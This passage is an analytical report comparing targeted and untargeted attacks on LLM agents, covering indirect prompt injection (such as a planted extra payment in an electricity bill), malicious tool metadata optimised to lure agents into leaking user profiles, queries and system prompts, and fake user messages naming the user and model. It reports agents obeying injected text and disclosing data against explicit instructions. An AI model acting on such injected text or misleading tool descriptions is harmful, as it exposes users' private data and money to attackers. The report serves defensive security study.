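# Targeted and untargeted attacks on LLM agents: how knowledge of the user's context changes attack success and privacy leakage

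## How agents are attacked, and what an attacker may know

An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out a user's task by calling tools, such as programs that search a mailbox or send a payment, and reading what they return. The agent chooses each step based on text it has just read, so anyone who can place text where the agent will read it may be able to influence that step. Attackers do this to redirect the agent or obtain the user's private data.

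Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *ARGUS* that the usual benchmarks for such attacks use generic attack text that ignores the surrounding task. A real attacker may know the victim's line of work, a name, or the agent's current task. In experiments between 2024 and 2026, the gain from this knowledge ranged from almost nothing to more than 50 percentage points.

### An assistant pays a bill

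Weng and colleagues use the example of a user who tells an assistant to pay the latest electricity bill. The request gives neither the amount nor the account, so the assistant has to search the inbox, open the newest bill and pass both details from it to the payment tool. After each step, the software adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text the model uses to work out what to do next. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents, divides that context into four parts: the developer's instructions, the user's request, the agent's own part and anything from the environment. The bill belongs to the environment, and someone other than the user wrote it.

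The model receives all of this as one sequence. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that only marker symbols separate the user's request from a returned email. The model processes both in the same way, and nothing in its architecture makes it treat the request as an instruction and the email as mere information.

Indirect prompt injection takes advantage of this. The attacker places instructions in material that the agent reads, so they never need to address the agent directly. The bill could include an instruction to also send the same amount to a second account as a service charge. If the assistant makes the second payment, the attack has worked, and the user may not notice because the real bill is paid too. Attackers can also use sources other than email. *LivePI* lists group chats, local files, web pages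 and the responses of other software, and Weng and colleagues add the agent's stored memory, installed skills and messages from other agents.

Users often want an agent to follow instructions that it finds in a document, so the agent can't simply ignore them all. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains an instruction to send a completed report to a certain address. That instruction is content to report if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has told the agent to do what the document asks. So whether a sentence counts as an attack depends on the task, and an attacker who knows the task can write a sentence that seems to belong to it.

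The other route is a malicious tool, which an attacker publishes, typically on an open marketplace, to collect whatever data the agent passes to it. This works without hidden instructions. The agent's context contains a name and a description for each available tool, and the agent uses them to choose which tool to call. If the assistant picks the attacker's tool for some step of the bill payment and fills in the user's name and address because the tool has fields for them, the attacker receives that data. Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) study this route in *Attractive Metadata Attack*.

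### What the attacker may know

Contextual knowledge means what the attacker knows of the user's field, tools, names, current task, earlier conversations or private data. An attacker with none of this knowledge writes an attack that could work on anybody, but may still know the software very well. Hofer and colleagues assume an adversary who has the agent's prompt templates and tool specifications, and they treat knowledge of the user's task separately. This separation seems right, since anyone can study a widely used product without knowing any of its users.

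At the next level, the attacker knows the agent's field and tools, for example that it handles finance and has a tool for managing portfolios. Mo and colleagues compare malicious tools written with and without this knowledge. The attacker may also know the user's name and the model's name, which is a small addition. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) test what these names contribute in *AgentDojo*, a set of simulated office, Slack, travel and banking tasks that much later work builds on. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) attack a banking agent and include both names in their standard attack text, so their results cannot show what the names add.

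Some attackers know little beyond their own side of a transaction. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) makes this a rule by letting the attacker write only what someone in its role could know, or what it openly makes up. A buyer who wants a refund, for example, knows what was in the parcel but can't see the seller's internal records.

In several experiments, the attacker knows the user's current task and uses that knowledge in different ways. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP!*, reword text on a web page so that it mentions what the user asked for. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, use the task to choose the attacker's goal, which is a slightly wrong or harmful version of the answer the user wanted. Weng and colleagues fit the injection to the document that the agent needs for its decision, as in the electricity bill. An attacker can sometimes infer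 the task without spying. For example, whoever controls the text of an event page can guess that a visiting agent wants the details of the event.

A user's earlier conversations with the agent are harder for an attacker to obtain. In the experiments in *ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can read a past conversation but cannot change it, and later plants one message that refers to something in it, such as a failed transfer.

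At the far end, the attacker knows private facts about the user. In *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025), an outside agent, like one an insurer or a travel company might run, talks to the user's assistant. Its requests draw on the user's full profile, so each one targets information that exists. The requests vary in how closely the requested item relates to the task.

This order is approximate. A stranger can know someone's name without knowing their job, and many details of a user's private life are easier to find than what the user has just typed. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026), which deals with fraud against people, sorts the personal context that attackers exploit into location, relationships, interests, sentiment and events. It uses material from public Instagram posts.

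The expectation that knowledge of the victim helps an attacker also comes from fraud against people. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which phishing that drew on the victim's social network succeeded 72% of the time, against 16% without it. The effect was smaller in *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey in which 180 US workers saw simulated phishing emails with four rising levels of workplace detail. The share of answers in which people said they would open the link rose from 31.9% to 43.0%, though the survey did not measure real clicks. Incorrect details made people suspicious.

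This lesson may not carry over to agents. Hofer and colleagues used automated search to write injections for an attacker who knew the exact task and the contents of the environment, and for one who had only a set of representative tasks and needed a single general text that worked across them. They tested two small open-weight models and GPT-5, a closed commercial model. The general attacks did at least as well as the specific ones. They suggest this is partly because the agent already has the missing details in its context, so the injection only has to get the agent to use them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker's knowledge, because the search for a general attack also had many more examples to learn from. Still, it shows that an attacker can sometimes rely on the victim's agent to supply the context.

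### Three meanings of "targeted"

Here, an attack is targeted if the attacker writes it using contextual knowledge of the victim, and untargeted if the attacker writes it without that knowledge and could use it against any user. Mo and colleagues use the terms in nearly the same way, but the knowledge they consider covers only the agent's field and tools.

In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti and colleagues call a success "targeted" when the agent carries out the particular action the attacker wanted, such as a payment to a given account, regardless of what the attacker knows about the user. Their "untargeted" rate is the share of cases in which the agent fails to complete the user's task cleanly, whatever else it does. An attack that names nobody and could be sent to any inbox can therefore have a high targeted success rate. The many studies that build on *AgentDojo* tend to use the term the same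 way.

In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) had 84 people talk to manipulative chatbots. They called an attack targeted when the chatbot sought one type of information, although the attacker knew nothing about the person beforehand. Chatbots that sought login-type data got some in 43.7% of the dialogues, while chatbots that sought no particular type got none.

### Success, utility and leakage

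The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. Each group of researchers defines its own goal, and some goals are much easier to reach than others.

| Study | An attempt succeeds when |
|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues | the simulated environment shows that the agent carried out the attacker's action |
| Mo and colleagues | the agent calls the attacker's tool |
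| Korgul and colleagues | the agent clicks the attacker's link or button once |
| Gong and colleagues | at least one of three attacks on the same task brings about the wrong or harmful outcome |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | any item of sensitive data gets out |

Attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on the number of tries. If each try succeeded 20% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of three would succeed in 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% of cases. Comparing ASR levels across studies is therefore mostly pointless, and the useful quantity is the gap in ASR between two attacks within one study.

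Utility is the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completes. Researchers measure it without an attack, to see how capable the agent is, and again under attack. Utility helps in interpreting a low ASR, because an attack may fail only because the agent isn't capable enough to carry it out. Debenedetti and colleagues note that weak models often fail to achieve the attacker's goal even when the injection misleads them. Han and colleagues also report how often the agent completes both the user's task and the attacker's. Completing both is probably the best outcome for the attacker, since the user gets what they asked for and has little reason to investigate.

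A gap in ASR can look large or small depending on whether it is expressed as a ratio or a difference. In two invented cases, knowledge of the victim raises ASR from 2% to 12% and from 50% to 80%. The first increase is sixfold but only 10 percentage points, or ten more successes per hundred attempts. The second is only 1.6-fold but 30 points, or thirty more successes. The ratio is useful when an attacker needs a single success, because the knowledge reduces the expected number of attempts from 50 to about 8 in the first case but hardly changes it in the second. But a ratio alone doesn't show how rare success was without the knowledge, and it can't grow much when the untargeted attack already works most of the time.

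Published figures give increases in attack success as both relative changes and percentage points. Korgul and colleagues report that light tailoring to the task raised the attack success rate (ASR) "by up to nearly six times". Zhang and colleagues report that manipulative strategies raised the success of their targeted chatbots by 205.4%. The share of dialogues that yielded the information sought rose from 20.2% to 61.7%, an increase of 41.5 percentage points.

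Privacy leakage is how much of the user's private data reaches the attacker. Mo and colleagues score it by comparing the leaked text with the original facts character by character, on a scale where a higher value means that more got out. An average of this kind mixes two things, whether the attack worked and how much came out when it did. If failed attacks leak nothing, then

leakage = ASR × average share of the data disclosed per successful attack.

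Suppose that an untargeted attack works in 30 of 100 attempts and takes all ten of the user's data fields each time it works, while a targeted attack works in 60 of 100 attempts but takes only five fields each time. Average leakage is 30% for both attacks, so leakage alone doesn't show that the attacker's knowledge doubled the number of victims and halved the loss to each.

With the commercial model GPT-4o-mini, Mo and colleagues measured an ASR of 81.43% and leakage of 81.12% for tools written with knowledge of the field, against 23.10% and 22.99% for tools written without it. Leakage divided by ASR is more than 99% in both cases, so knowledge of the field changed how often the agent called the tool but made practically no difference to what it then handed over.

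The banking agent of Alizadeh and colleagues behaved differently. Their ASR included any leaked item as a success, so they also counted password leaks separately. When the attack requested a password together with one other item, only two of the six models disclosed the password (GPT-3.5 Turbo in 18.75% of cases and Llama-4 in 12.50%). Other models leaked the other item but not the password.

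## Malicious tools written for a known field or for any field

A malicious tool collects nothing until an agent calls it, so its publisher needs the agent to prefer it. The Attractive Metadata Attack of Mo and colleagues tries to create that preference. They tested it both for an attacker who knows the agent's field and tools and for one who knows neither, using the same models and measures. This comparison is the most direct test of how much contextual knowledge helps an attacker who publishes tools.

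### How an agent picks a tool

Each tool on the agent's list has a name, a description and a schema, which states the inputs (parameters) that the tool accepts. Developers call these the tool's metadata. The model can't see the tool's program and sees its result only after calling it, so it chooses a tool by comparing the request with the metadata. If a financial adviser asks how risky a client's holdings are, the model calls a portfolio analysis tool rather than a calendar tool because the portfolio tool's metadata matches the request better.

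Once the agent has chosen a tool, it fills in each parameter with any matching information from its context, even if the task doesn't require that information.

The attacker needs control only of a tool's metadata, which the tool's publisher writes. Mo and colleagues assume that the attacker can publish tools and study public tool collections, but can't change the agent's design, training data or system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).

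To compare one set of metadata with another, they use the invocation probability, which is the share of queries for which the agent chooses the malicious tool:

invocation probability = queries for which the agent calls the malicious tool ÷ all queries tried.

A tool that the agent calls for 17 of 20 queries has an invocation probability of 85%. The attacker has a language model write variations on a few starting versions of the metadata and measures the invocation probability of each variation. The attacker carries the variations that score well or improve most on their predecessor into the next round, and stops when one passes a set threshold or after a fixed number of rounds.

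### The same attack with and without the field

Mo and colleagues simulated ten workplaces, among them IT operations, portfolio management, online retail and academic search. Each agent had tools specific to its field and an invented user profile with 11 personal details, such as name, address and phone number. The system prompt marked all of these details as not to be disclosed, so every leak in the experiment went against an explicit instruction.

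The targeted attacker can write for, say, a healthcare agent with a tool for prescriptions, while the untargeted one has to write a tool that could appeal to an agent in any field. Three of the four models were open-weight (Google's Gemma-3 27B, Meta's LLaMA-3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 32B), and the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, was commercial.

| Model | ASR, targeted | ASR, untargeted | Gap in points | Leakage, targeted | Leakage, untargeted |
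|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 95.58% | 83.10% | 12.48 | 94.69% | 81.49% |
| LLaMA-3.3 70B | 94.80% | 76.55% | 18.25 | 94.80% | 76.45% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 94.54% | 38.95% | 55.59 | 92.63% | 38.53% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.43% | 23.10% | 58.33 | 81.12% | 22.99% |

Knowing the field helped the attacker against every model, but by very different amounts. The models differed much less in how they treated a tool that fit the job (targeted rates were within about 14 points of each other) than in how they treated one that claimed to suit every job (untargeted rates were spread over 60 points). Gemma and LLaMA called the all-purpose tool most of the time. Qwen and GPT-4o-mini usually did not, and knowing the field roughly doubled or tripled the number of victims for an attacker facing either model.

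Mo and colleagues describe the untargeted attack as only slightly weaker than the targeted one, which is fair for Gemma but not for Qwen or GPT-4o-mini. The success rates of 81% to 95% in their abstract are for the targeted attack.

The split more likely reflects how closely a tool's description has to match a request before the model acts on it than whether the model is open-weight or commercial. Qwen is open-weight, but it falls in the same group as GPT-4o-mini. Mo and colleagues call these two models the more cautious ones, though they ran no experiment to isolate the cause. If this explanation is right, such caution protects users from attackers who don't know them and use a generic tool, but does very little against an attacker who writes a tool for their profession.

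The gap remained when Mo and colleagues tested metadata that a language model had written on request, without any search. It was 9.80 points for Gemma, 16.40 for LLaMA, 60.80 for Qwen and 65.57 for GPT-4o-mini. Without this test, the gap could have been due to the search rather than to knowledge of the field, because a description for ten fields is harder to optimise than a description for one. Hofer and colleagues' comparison of general and specific injections had a similar problem.

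In a rough comparison using the same baseline, a targeted description written without any search did at least as well against all four models as the best untargeted description the search found. Against GPT-4o-mini, the targeted description succeeded in 72.40% of attempts and the untargeted one in 23.10%. The figures were 86.40% and 38.95% for Qwen, and 90.40% and 76.55% for LLaMA. For Gemma they were nearly equal, at 83.60% and 83.10%.

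### Calling the tool and filling it in

As with GPT-4o-mini, leakage nearly equals ASR for the three open-weight models, whose leakage is 98% to 100% of their ASR in both settings. Once an agent called a tool written for any field, it filled in the parameters about as often as it did for a tool written for the known field.

That result is a little surprising, because a person who had reluctantly agreed to use an unfamiliar service might still hesitate over the form. After choosing the tool, these models apparently filled in the form without making a separate decision about it, despite the instruction in the system prompt.

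Mo and colleagues found one exception among the 11 fields, the credit card number, which models were more reluctant to pass on. They interpret this as mild caution about sensitive numbers when nothing in the context explains the request, though it wasn't strong enough to prevent leaks. This may be the only case where a fitting tool description affected what the model filled in as well as whether it called the tool.

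Besides the profile, the user's query and the agent's role description in the system prompt also leaked. In a further test, the researchers measured how much of each reached the attacker. Both are useful for a follow-up attack because the attacker can learn from them what the user is doing and how the developer has set up the agent.

| Model | Query, targeted | Query, untargeted | System prompt, targeted | System prompt, untargeted |
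|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 74.92% | 45.91% | 88.20% | 62.85% |
| LLaMA-3.3 70B | 92.52% | 78.59% | 97.03% | 86.56% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 95.56% | 45.09% | 69.55% | 32.16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.51% | 21.46% | 76.96% | 23.22% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the gaps are 58.05 points for queries and 53.74 for system prompts, close to the gap for the personal profile. LLaMA again has the smallest gaps, at 13.93 and 10.47 points. These results don't show whether knowledge affected what the agent passed on or only how often it called the tools. Separating the two would require the tool-call rate in this test. The ASR from the main experiment can't be used instead, because LLaMA's untargeted leakage of system prompts (86.56%) is higher than its untargeted ASR in that experiment (76.55%), so the agent must have called the tools at a different rate here.

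Mo and colleagues repeated the comparison with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard published by Anthropic in 2024 that many agents use to connect to outside tools. The protocol gives every tool the same formal interface, but it doesn't check whether a tool's description is true. Targeted success remained between 81.05% and 88.21%. Untargeted success was 75.40% for Gemma, 58.56% for LLaMA, 27.33% for Qwen and 20.33% for GPT-4o-mini. The largest change was in LLaMA's untargeted rate, which fell by 18 points, and the gap between its targeted and untargeted rates grew from 18 points to 27. For Qwen and GPT-4o-mini, the gap was about 61 points.

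### What a command or a warning does to the gap

The gap changed substantially, in opposite directions, under two further conditions. In one, the attacker added an explicit injected command to use the malicious tool. In the other, the developer added system prompt rules telling the agent to reject tools whose metadata or behaviour looked hostile or out of place. The figures below are targeted ASR minus untargeted ASR, in percentage points.

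| Model | Attack alone | Under MCP | With a warning | With an injected command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 12.48 | 9.10 | 28.20 | −3.87 |
| LLaMA-3.3 70B | 18.25 | 27.22 | 32.80 | −0.08 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 55.59 | 60.88 | 61.06 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.33 | 60.72 | 65.97 | 0.37 |

With the command, GPT-4o-mini called the targeted tool in 97.57% of attempts and the untargeted one in 97.20%, which narrowed the gap from 58 points to less than half a point. For Gemma, the untargeted tool did slightly better. The large gaps in the main experiment therefore apply to attackers who try to persuade the agent through the tool's description alone. Knowing the field gives almost no advantage to an attacker who can also give the agent a command that it obeys.

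It is hard to say how much of this was due to the command. Mo and colleagues report results for the command without the optimised metadata only in the targeted setting, where it succeeded in 75.80% to 92.20% of attempts. LLaMA obeyed the command alone in 75.80% of attempts and called the untargeted tool, which had both the command and an all-purpose description, in 99.55%. If the command works equally well in both settings, the description contributed something, but this assumption can't be checked without an untargeted run of the command alone.

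One of the defences in the experiment rewrites the user's query to strip out injected content. It cut the success of the bare command by between 5.8 and 26 points, which suggests that the command was in the query or attached to it. Someone who only publishes a tool can't normally write in the query, and would have to put the command in the tool's description.

Commands in a malicious tool's description make it easier to detect. A later paper, *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026), compared five attacks on tool selection, including the Attractive Metadata Attack. Its language-model detector flagged 90.1% of descriptions with a conspicuous tag demanding attention, 85.3% of those from ToolHijacker, an earlier attack that uses strong imperatives, and none from the Attractive Metadata Attack. Human participants ranked six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6).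 The average rank was 3.81 for descriptions from the Attractive Metadata Attack, 4.03 for honest ones and 2.57 for tagged ones.

An attacker who doesn't know the user's field can compensate with a command, but the command makes the tool easier to detect, and an attacker who knows the field doesn't need it. This trade-off seems to describe the value of contextual knowledge better than the 58 points alone.

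The warning had the reverse effect, lowering untargeted success more than targeted success for every model. Targeted success fell by 6.58 percentage points for Gemma, 4.40 for LLaMA, 4.29 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.08 for Qwen. Untargeted success fell by 22.30 points for Gemma, 18.95 for LLaMA, 11.93 for GPT-4o-mini and 5.55 for Qwen, which left GPT-4o-mini at 11.17%, about half its earlier rate. This is probably because a model told to look for oddities can more easily notice a generic tool asking for a home address in a portfolio workflow than a tool that seems to belong there.

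A developer who tested such a warning only against generic attacks would therefore greatly overestimate how well it works. On Gemma, it would appear to stop more than a quarter of otherwise successful attacks, but it stops only about 7% of the targeted ones. The warning also does nothing about commands. With both the warning and query rewriting in place, attacks that combined metadata with a command still succeeded in more than 91% of attempts on every model, whether or not the attacker knew the field.

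### Reasons for caution about the figures

GPT-4o-mini is the only commercial model in the comparison. It is a small model from 2024, so it can't represent commercial models in general, especially those of late 2026. Mo and colleagues added Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode when they presented the work at NeurIPS in 2025, but that is another open-weight model.

The published rates have no error margins. This matters little for gaps of 55 or 58 points, which chance could not plausibly produce, but it matters more for Gemma. If each rate came from 500 independent attempts, chance could move a rate near 90% by about 2.6 points in either direction. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because attempts that share a tool and a scenario are not independent. Chance would still not explain the 12-point gap, but it might explain Gemma's reversal of 3.87 points under the injected command.

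The utility figures only partly support Mo and colleagues' report that the attack leaves the user's tasks almost unaffected. Completion was between 85.86% and 99.67% with targeted tools, but GPT-4o-mini completed only 46.30% of its tasks with untargeted ones. Oddly, completion roughly doubled, to 97.30%, when the same untargeted attack included the command to use the malicious tool. Under MCP, completion and ASR are identical or nearly so in several rows (for example, both are 27.33% for Qwen with untargeted tools).

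The measure of completion probably gives credit for any coherent run of tool calls, including calls to the attacker's tool. If so, many of the failed untargeted attacks on GPT-4o-mini would be runs in which the agent did nothing useful, rather than runs in which it recognized the malicious tool and used a legitimate one. Those stalled runs would explain part of the gap between the targeted and untargeted settings, but they can't explain all of it. If every successful attack occurred in a completed run, which the figures allow, GPT-4o-mini called the malicious tool in 94.8% of completed runs in the targeted setting and 49.9% in the untargeted one, a difference of about 45 points. The same calculation for Qwen gives 97.4% and 45.8%, a difference of nearly 52 points.

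The experiment also varies two kinds of knowledge together. The targeted attacker knows both the field and the tools, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. This matters for judging how much effort an attack takes. Finding out which tools a particular firm's agent uses may take some work, but learning the field takes almost none, because someone who publishes a tool for managing portfolios can expect that mostly people who manage portfolios will install it.

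*MalTool* (2026), a study of the harmful code inside such tools, lists three requirements for a complete attack: a user has to install the tool, the agent has to select it, and the code has to do the damage. Mo and colleagues skip the first step by starting with the malicious tool already on the agent's list, so their ASR is a rate among users who have installed it. More users might install an all-purpose tool than a specialised one, or fewer might. If four times as many GPT-4o-mini users installed it, it would have about as many victims as the targeted tool, despite the 58-point gap.

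### Newer models

Dai and colleagues retested the Attractive Metadata Attack on newer models under harder conditions. The agent had 10 tools, including a malicious one and a legitimate one that did the same job, and an attempt succeeded only if the agent chose the malicious one. The attacker had no access to the victim's agent and practised on LLaMA-3.3 70B. On GPT-5, the attack succeeded in 67.38% of attempts with tools taken from real marketplaces and in 63.83% with tools from MetaTool, an older benchmark. On the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B, the rates were 73.76% and 51.06%, respectively. In tasks that required several tools, success against LLaMA-3.3 70B fell to about 43%.

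So the attack still works, and GPT-5 was no safer than the open-weight models in the same test. Dai and colleagues' own attack, which gets more detailed feedback from its practice agent, reached 92.13% on GPT-5. But all of these attackers write for a known type of task, such as adding a record to a database, even though they don't know the exact wording of the user's request. The experiment had no untargeted version, so it can't show whether GPT-5 ignores all-purpose tools as GPT-4o-mini does.

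*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hint of how knowledge of the context affects attack success. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebMCP, a new protocol through which a website offers its own tools to a visiting agent. The attacker controls a third-party script on the page, such as an advertising component, and uses it to add a malicious tool during the visit. With neutral metadata, none of the models called the added tool. When the description presented the tool as a required step in the site's own workflow, GPT-5.4 and Claude called it every time and Gemini called it in 80% of runs.

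The attacker's tool description in that experiment contains an order and also refers to the site's real tools, so the experiment can't show how well an order would work without knowledge of those tools. The zero does show that these models don't call a tool merely because it is on the list. Whether they do depends on the text that comes with it.

The results also cast some doubt on whether a command always closes the gap. In Lee and colleagues' main experiment, a description with this kind of command worked in 78% of runs on GPT-5.4, 62% on Gemini and only 38% on Claude. When they buried the command in a 1,203-word description padded with references to compliance standards, Claude never called the tool in 40 runs, while Gemini called it in 72%. GPT-4o-mini nearly always followed the command. For a model that follows it only about a third of the time, knowledge of the field might well matter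 again, but nobody has run that comparison.

### Tools that collect the whole context

A profile with 11 fields is easy to target because the attacker can declare one parameter for each field. Much of what an agent knows about a user isn't divided into fields, including the request just typed, the conversation so far, and the list of installed tools. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to obtain this information in *ContextLeak*. They stress that a tool the agent has selected still receives only what the agent passes to it, and they measure tool selection and leakage separately. Their leakage scores cover only the victims whose agent called the tool.

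The attacker knows which agent product the victim uses and which kinds of tool it accepts, but not the victim's request, earlier conversation, installed tools or underlying language model. The attacker therefore installs a copy of the agent and practises on 800 simulated users from ten fields, such as email, finance, medicine and travel. A language model learns from these trials to write tool names and descriptions that lead the agent to call the tool and pass on its context.

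This attack is targeted by this report's definition, though the attacker has only about the minimum knowledge that the term requires: the user's field. Jia and colleagues say that the tool should work regardless of the victim's request and other tools, which suggests an untargeted attack. However, the instructions for the model that writes the metadata include a slot for the category of task, and they specify a tool that suits any request within that category.

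The experiment does vary whether the attacker has practised in the victim's field. Jia and colleagues tested victims from the ten practice fields and from other fields, such as commerce and social media, using two separate collections of tools and requests. In the table, the percentage is the share of victims whose agent called the malicious tool. The number after it shows how complete the stolen material was, with 1 for a full copy. For the request and the conversation, it measures how closely the stolen text matches the original. For the tool list, it is the share of tools that the attacker learned of.

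| Victims | User's request | Earlier conversation | Tool list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised fields, same collection | 92%, 0.99 | 89%, 0.85 | 86%, 0.65 |
| New fields, same collection | 82%, 1.00 | 82%, 0.81 | 76%, 0.54 |
| Practised fields, other collection | 87%, 0.99 | 90%, 0.90 | 88%, 0.82 |
| New fields, other collection | 83%, 0.98 | 74%, 0.88 | 70%, 0.87 |

A new field lowered the share of calls by 7 to 10 points in the first collection and by 4 to 18 in the second. With 100 or 200 victims in each group, chance could explain the smaller differences but is unlikely to explain the drops of 16 and 18 points. The completeness of the data the agent passed on changed much less, and it rose for the tool lists in the second collection. This fits Mo and colleagues' results, where familiarity with the field affected the call but barely affected the data. The effect is far smaller than their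 55 or 58 points, as expected, because even the unpractised attacker here can write for the right field.

The separate measurements also show that the pattern has limits. Jia and colleagues adapted several earlier attacks, including ToolHijacker, to the same task. When the target was the earlier conversation, agents called ToolHijacker's tools for 83% of victims and ContextLeak's for 89%. The material ToolHijacker obtained scored 0.54, against 0.85 for ContextLeak. Multiplying the call rate by the score gives about 0.45 for ToolHijacker and 0.76 for ContextLeak, so most of the difference comes from what the agent passed on rather than how often it called the tool.

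The Attractive Metadata Attack did poorly in this test. Agents called its tools for 27% to 34% of victims, and the score for the user's request was only 0.20. This is hard to reconcile with Mo and colleagues' own result, in which over 90% of the query leaked from LLaMA and Qwen in the targeted setting, but the set-ups differed in several ways. Jia and colleagues used a much smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, both to write the metadata and to run the agent, and gave each user three to five honest tools from the same field. They argue that the attack fails because its search rewards only getting the tool called, not getting the agent to pass on its context. In Mo and colleagues' experiment, the declared parameters encouraged the agent to pass on context. An agent fills in an address when a parameter is named for one, whereas a free-text parameter lets it choose how much to include.

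Leakage and ASR therefore seem to be nearly equal only for tools that request specific items, not for malicious tools in general. The success rates also vary widely between studies. The same attack, written each time for a known field or task, had an ASR of 81% to 95% in Mo and colleagues' tests, 51% to 77% in Dai and colleagues' single-tool tests, and about 30% in this study.

ContextLeak also worked on commercial models that the attacker had not practised on. GPT-5.1 called the tool for 71% of victims when the target was the request, 67% for the conversation and 85% for the tool list, and it passed on nearly all of the targeted information. GPT-4.1 called the tool less often, for 56% to 65% of victims. Jia and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow a tool's stated requirements more faithfully. The results for these two models are consistent with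 that, but a handful of models from different families is weak evidence of a trend.

They also tested the attack on a product in everyday use, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent had 20 tools to choose from and picked the malicious one in 22 of 100 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 31%. When the agent called the malicious tool, it passed on most of the earlier conversation, with a score of 0.77. The lower rate may be due to the model, the larger number of competing tools, or both, and the test doesn't separate them.

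## Knowing the user's name

A user's name is usually even easier to learn than their field of work. Someone who emails the user often already knows it, because many addresses contain it. Two experiments tested what an attacker gains from knowing the names of the user and the model, and a third looked at the names of colleagues.

### Names in AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo in 2024. Each of its four environments has tools, invented data such as emails and bank statements, and places where an attacker's text can appear. There are 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, which range from sending an ordinary email to leaking a security code. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment (office work, Slack, travel and banking, in that order) gives the benchmark's test cases:

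(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629.

The researchers avoided using a language model to judge success because an injection that misleads the agent might mislead the judge too.

The main attack is a fake message from the user, with a request to do another job before the original one. The standard version includes the user's name and the model's name. It succeeded in 47.69% of cases on GPT-4o and 33.86% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both commercial models. On the open-weight models, it succeeded in 20.03% of cases on Llama 3 70B and 0.95% on Command R+.

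The researchers varied the names on GPT-4o to see what effect they had. The baseline message used "the user" and "the model" instead of names.

| Names in the message | ASR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 45.8% | |
| Wrong user | 23.2% | −22.6 |
| Wrong model | 23.7% | −22.1 |
| Correct user | 46.1% | +0.3 |
| Correct model | 44.8% | −1.0 |
| Both correct | 47.7% | +1.9 |

Getting both names right produced about 12 more successes in 629 cases, or about 2 percentage points. A rate near 48% could vary by 3.9 points in either direction by chance, so the true gain may well be zero. Using a wrong name reduced successes by around 140, far more than chance could explain.

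Other features of the attack mattered much more than correct names. Three wordings from earlier work, none of which pretend to come from the user, each succeeded in less than 6% of cases on GPT-4o. The baseline message without names succeeded in 45.8%, so nearly all of the improvement came from wording that an attacker could use against any user. Position also mattered, and injections near the end of a tool's response had an average success rate of up to 70%.

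A correct name probably adds so little because the agent already has it. AgentDojo's system prompt gives the user's name and employer, so an instruction that refers to "the user" is clear enough. This fits Hofer and colleagues' suggestion that a general injection can use details in the agent's context.

The same applies to other people's names. The US standards agency NIST later extended AgentDojo with new attacker goals, including making the agent send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user is due to meet. The attacker doesn't need to know who those people are, since the agent can find them in the calendar. NIST's testers frequently got agents to follow the malicious instructions in each of the new risk areas.

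Many later studies use AgentDojo's attack with the names included. The version in *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, has a slot for each name. Such tests assume the attacker knows both names, though leaving them out would have made little difference on GPT-4o. The attack also works less well on some newer models. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), it failed in all 20 banking cases on each of two undefended 2026 models.

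### The same test with personal data

In 2025, Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the name test with a different attack goal, which was to make a banking agent email out personal data it had seen while working for the user. They ran the test on GPT-4o, combining each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with four requests for data, for a total of 64 cases.

| Names in the message | ASR | Change in points | Change in AgentDojo |
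|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 12.69% | | |
| Wrong user | 11.1% | −1.59 | −22.6 |
| Wrong model | 11.1% | −1.59 | −22.1 |
| Correct user | 15.8% | +3.11 | +0.3 |
| Correct model | 14.25% | +1.56 | −1.0 |
| Both correct | 16.79% | +4.10 | +1.9 |

Alizadeh and colleagues write that knowing both names can substantially increase the attack's effectiveness. With 64 cases, however, the 4.1-point gain is only about three extra successes, and a wrong name reduces successes by one. Their results also vary by more than this. In their test of defences, undefended GPT-4o had an ASR of 7.8% on the same cases, 9 points below the result with both names correct, and they don't explain the difference.

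In both experiments, correct names helped attacks little, if at all. Wrong names removed half of the successes in AgentDojo but only an eighth here. Part of this difference could be chance, because the sample here is too small to rule out a much steeper drop.

The attacker's goal may also explain some of this result. Three of the four requests in the banking test mention a password, and GPT-4o was reluctant to give one out no matter who seemed to be asking. If the model refuses most of these requests because of the data involved, the name could decide the outcome in only a few cases.

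### The data requested and the user's task

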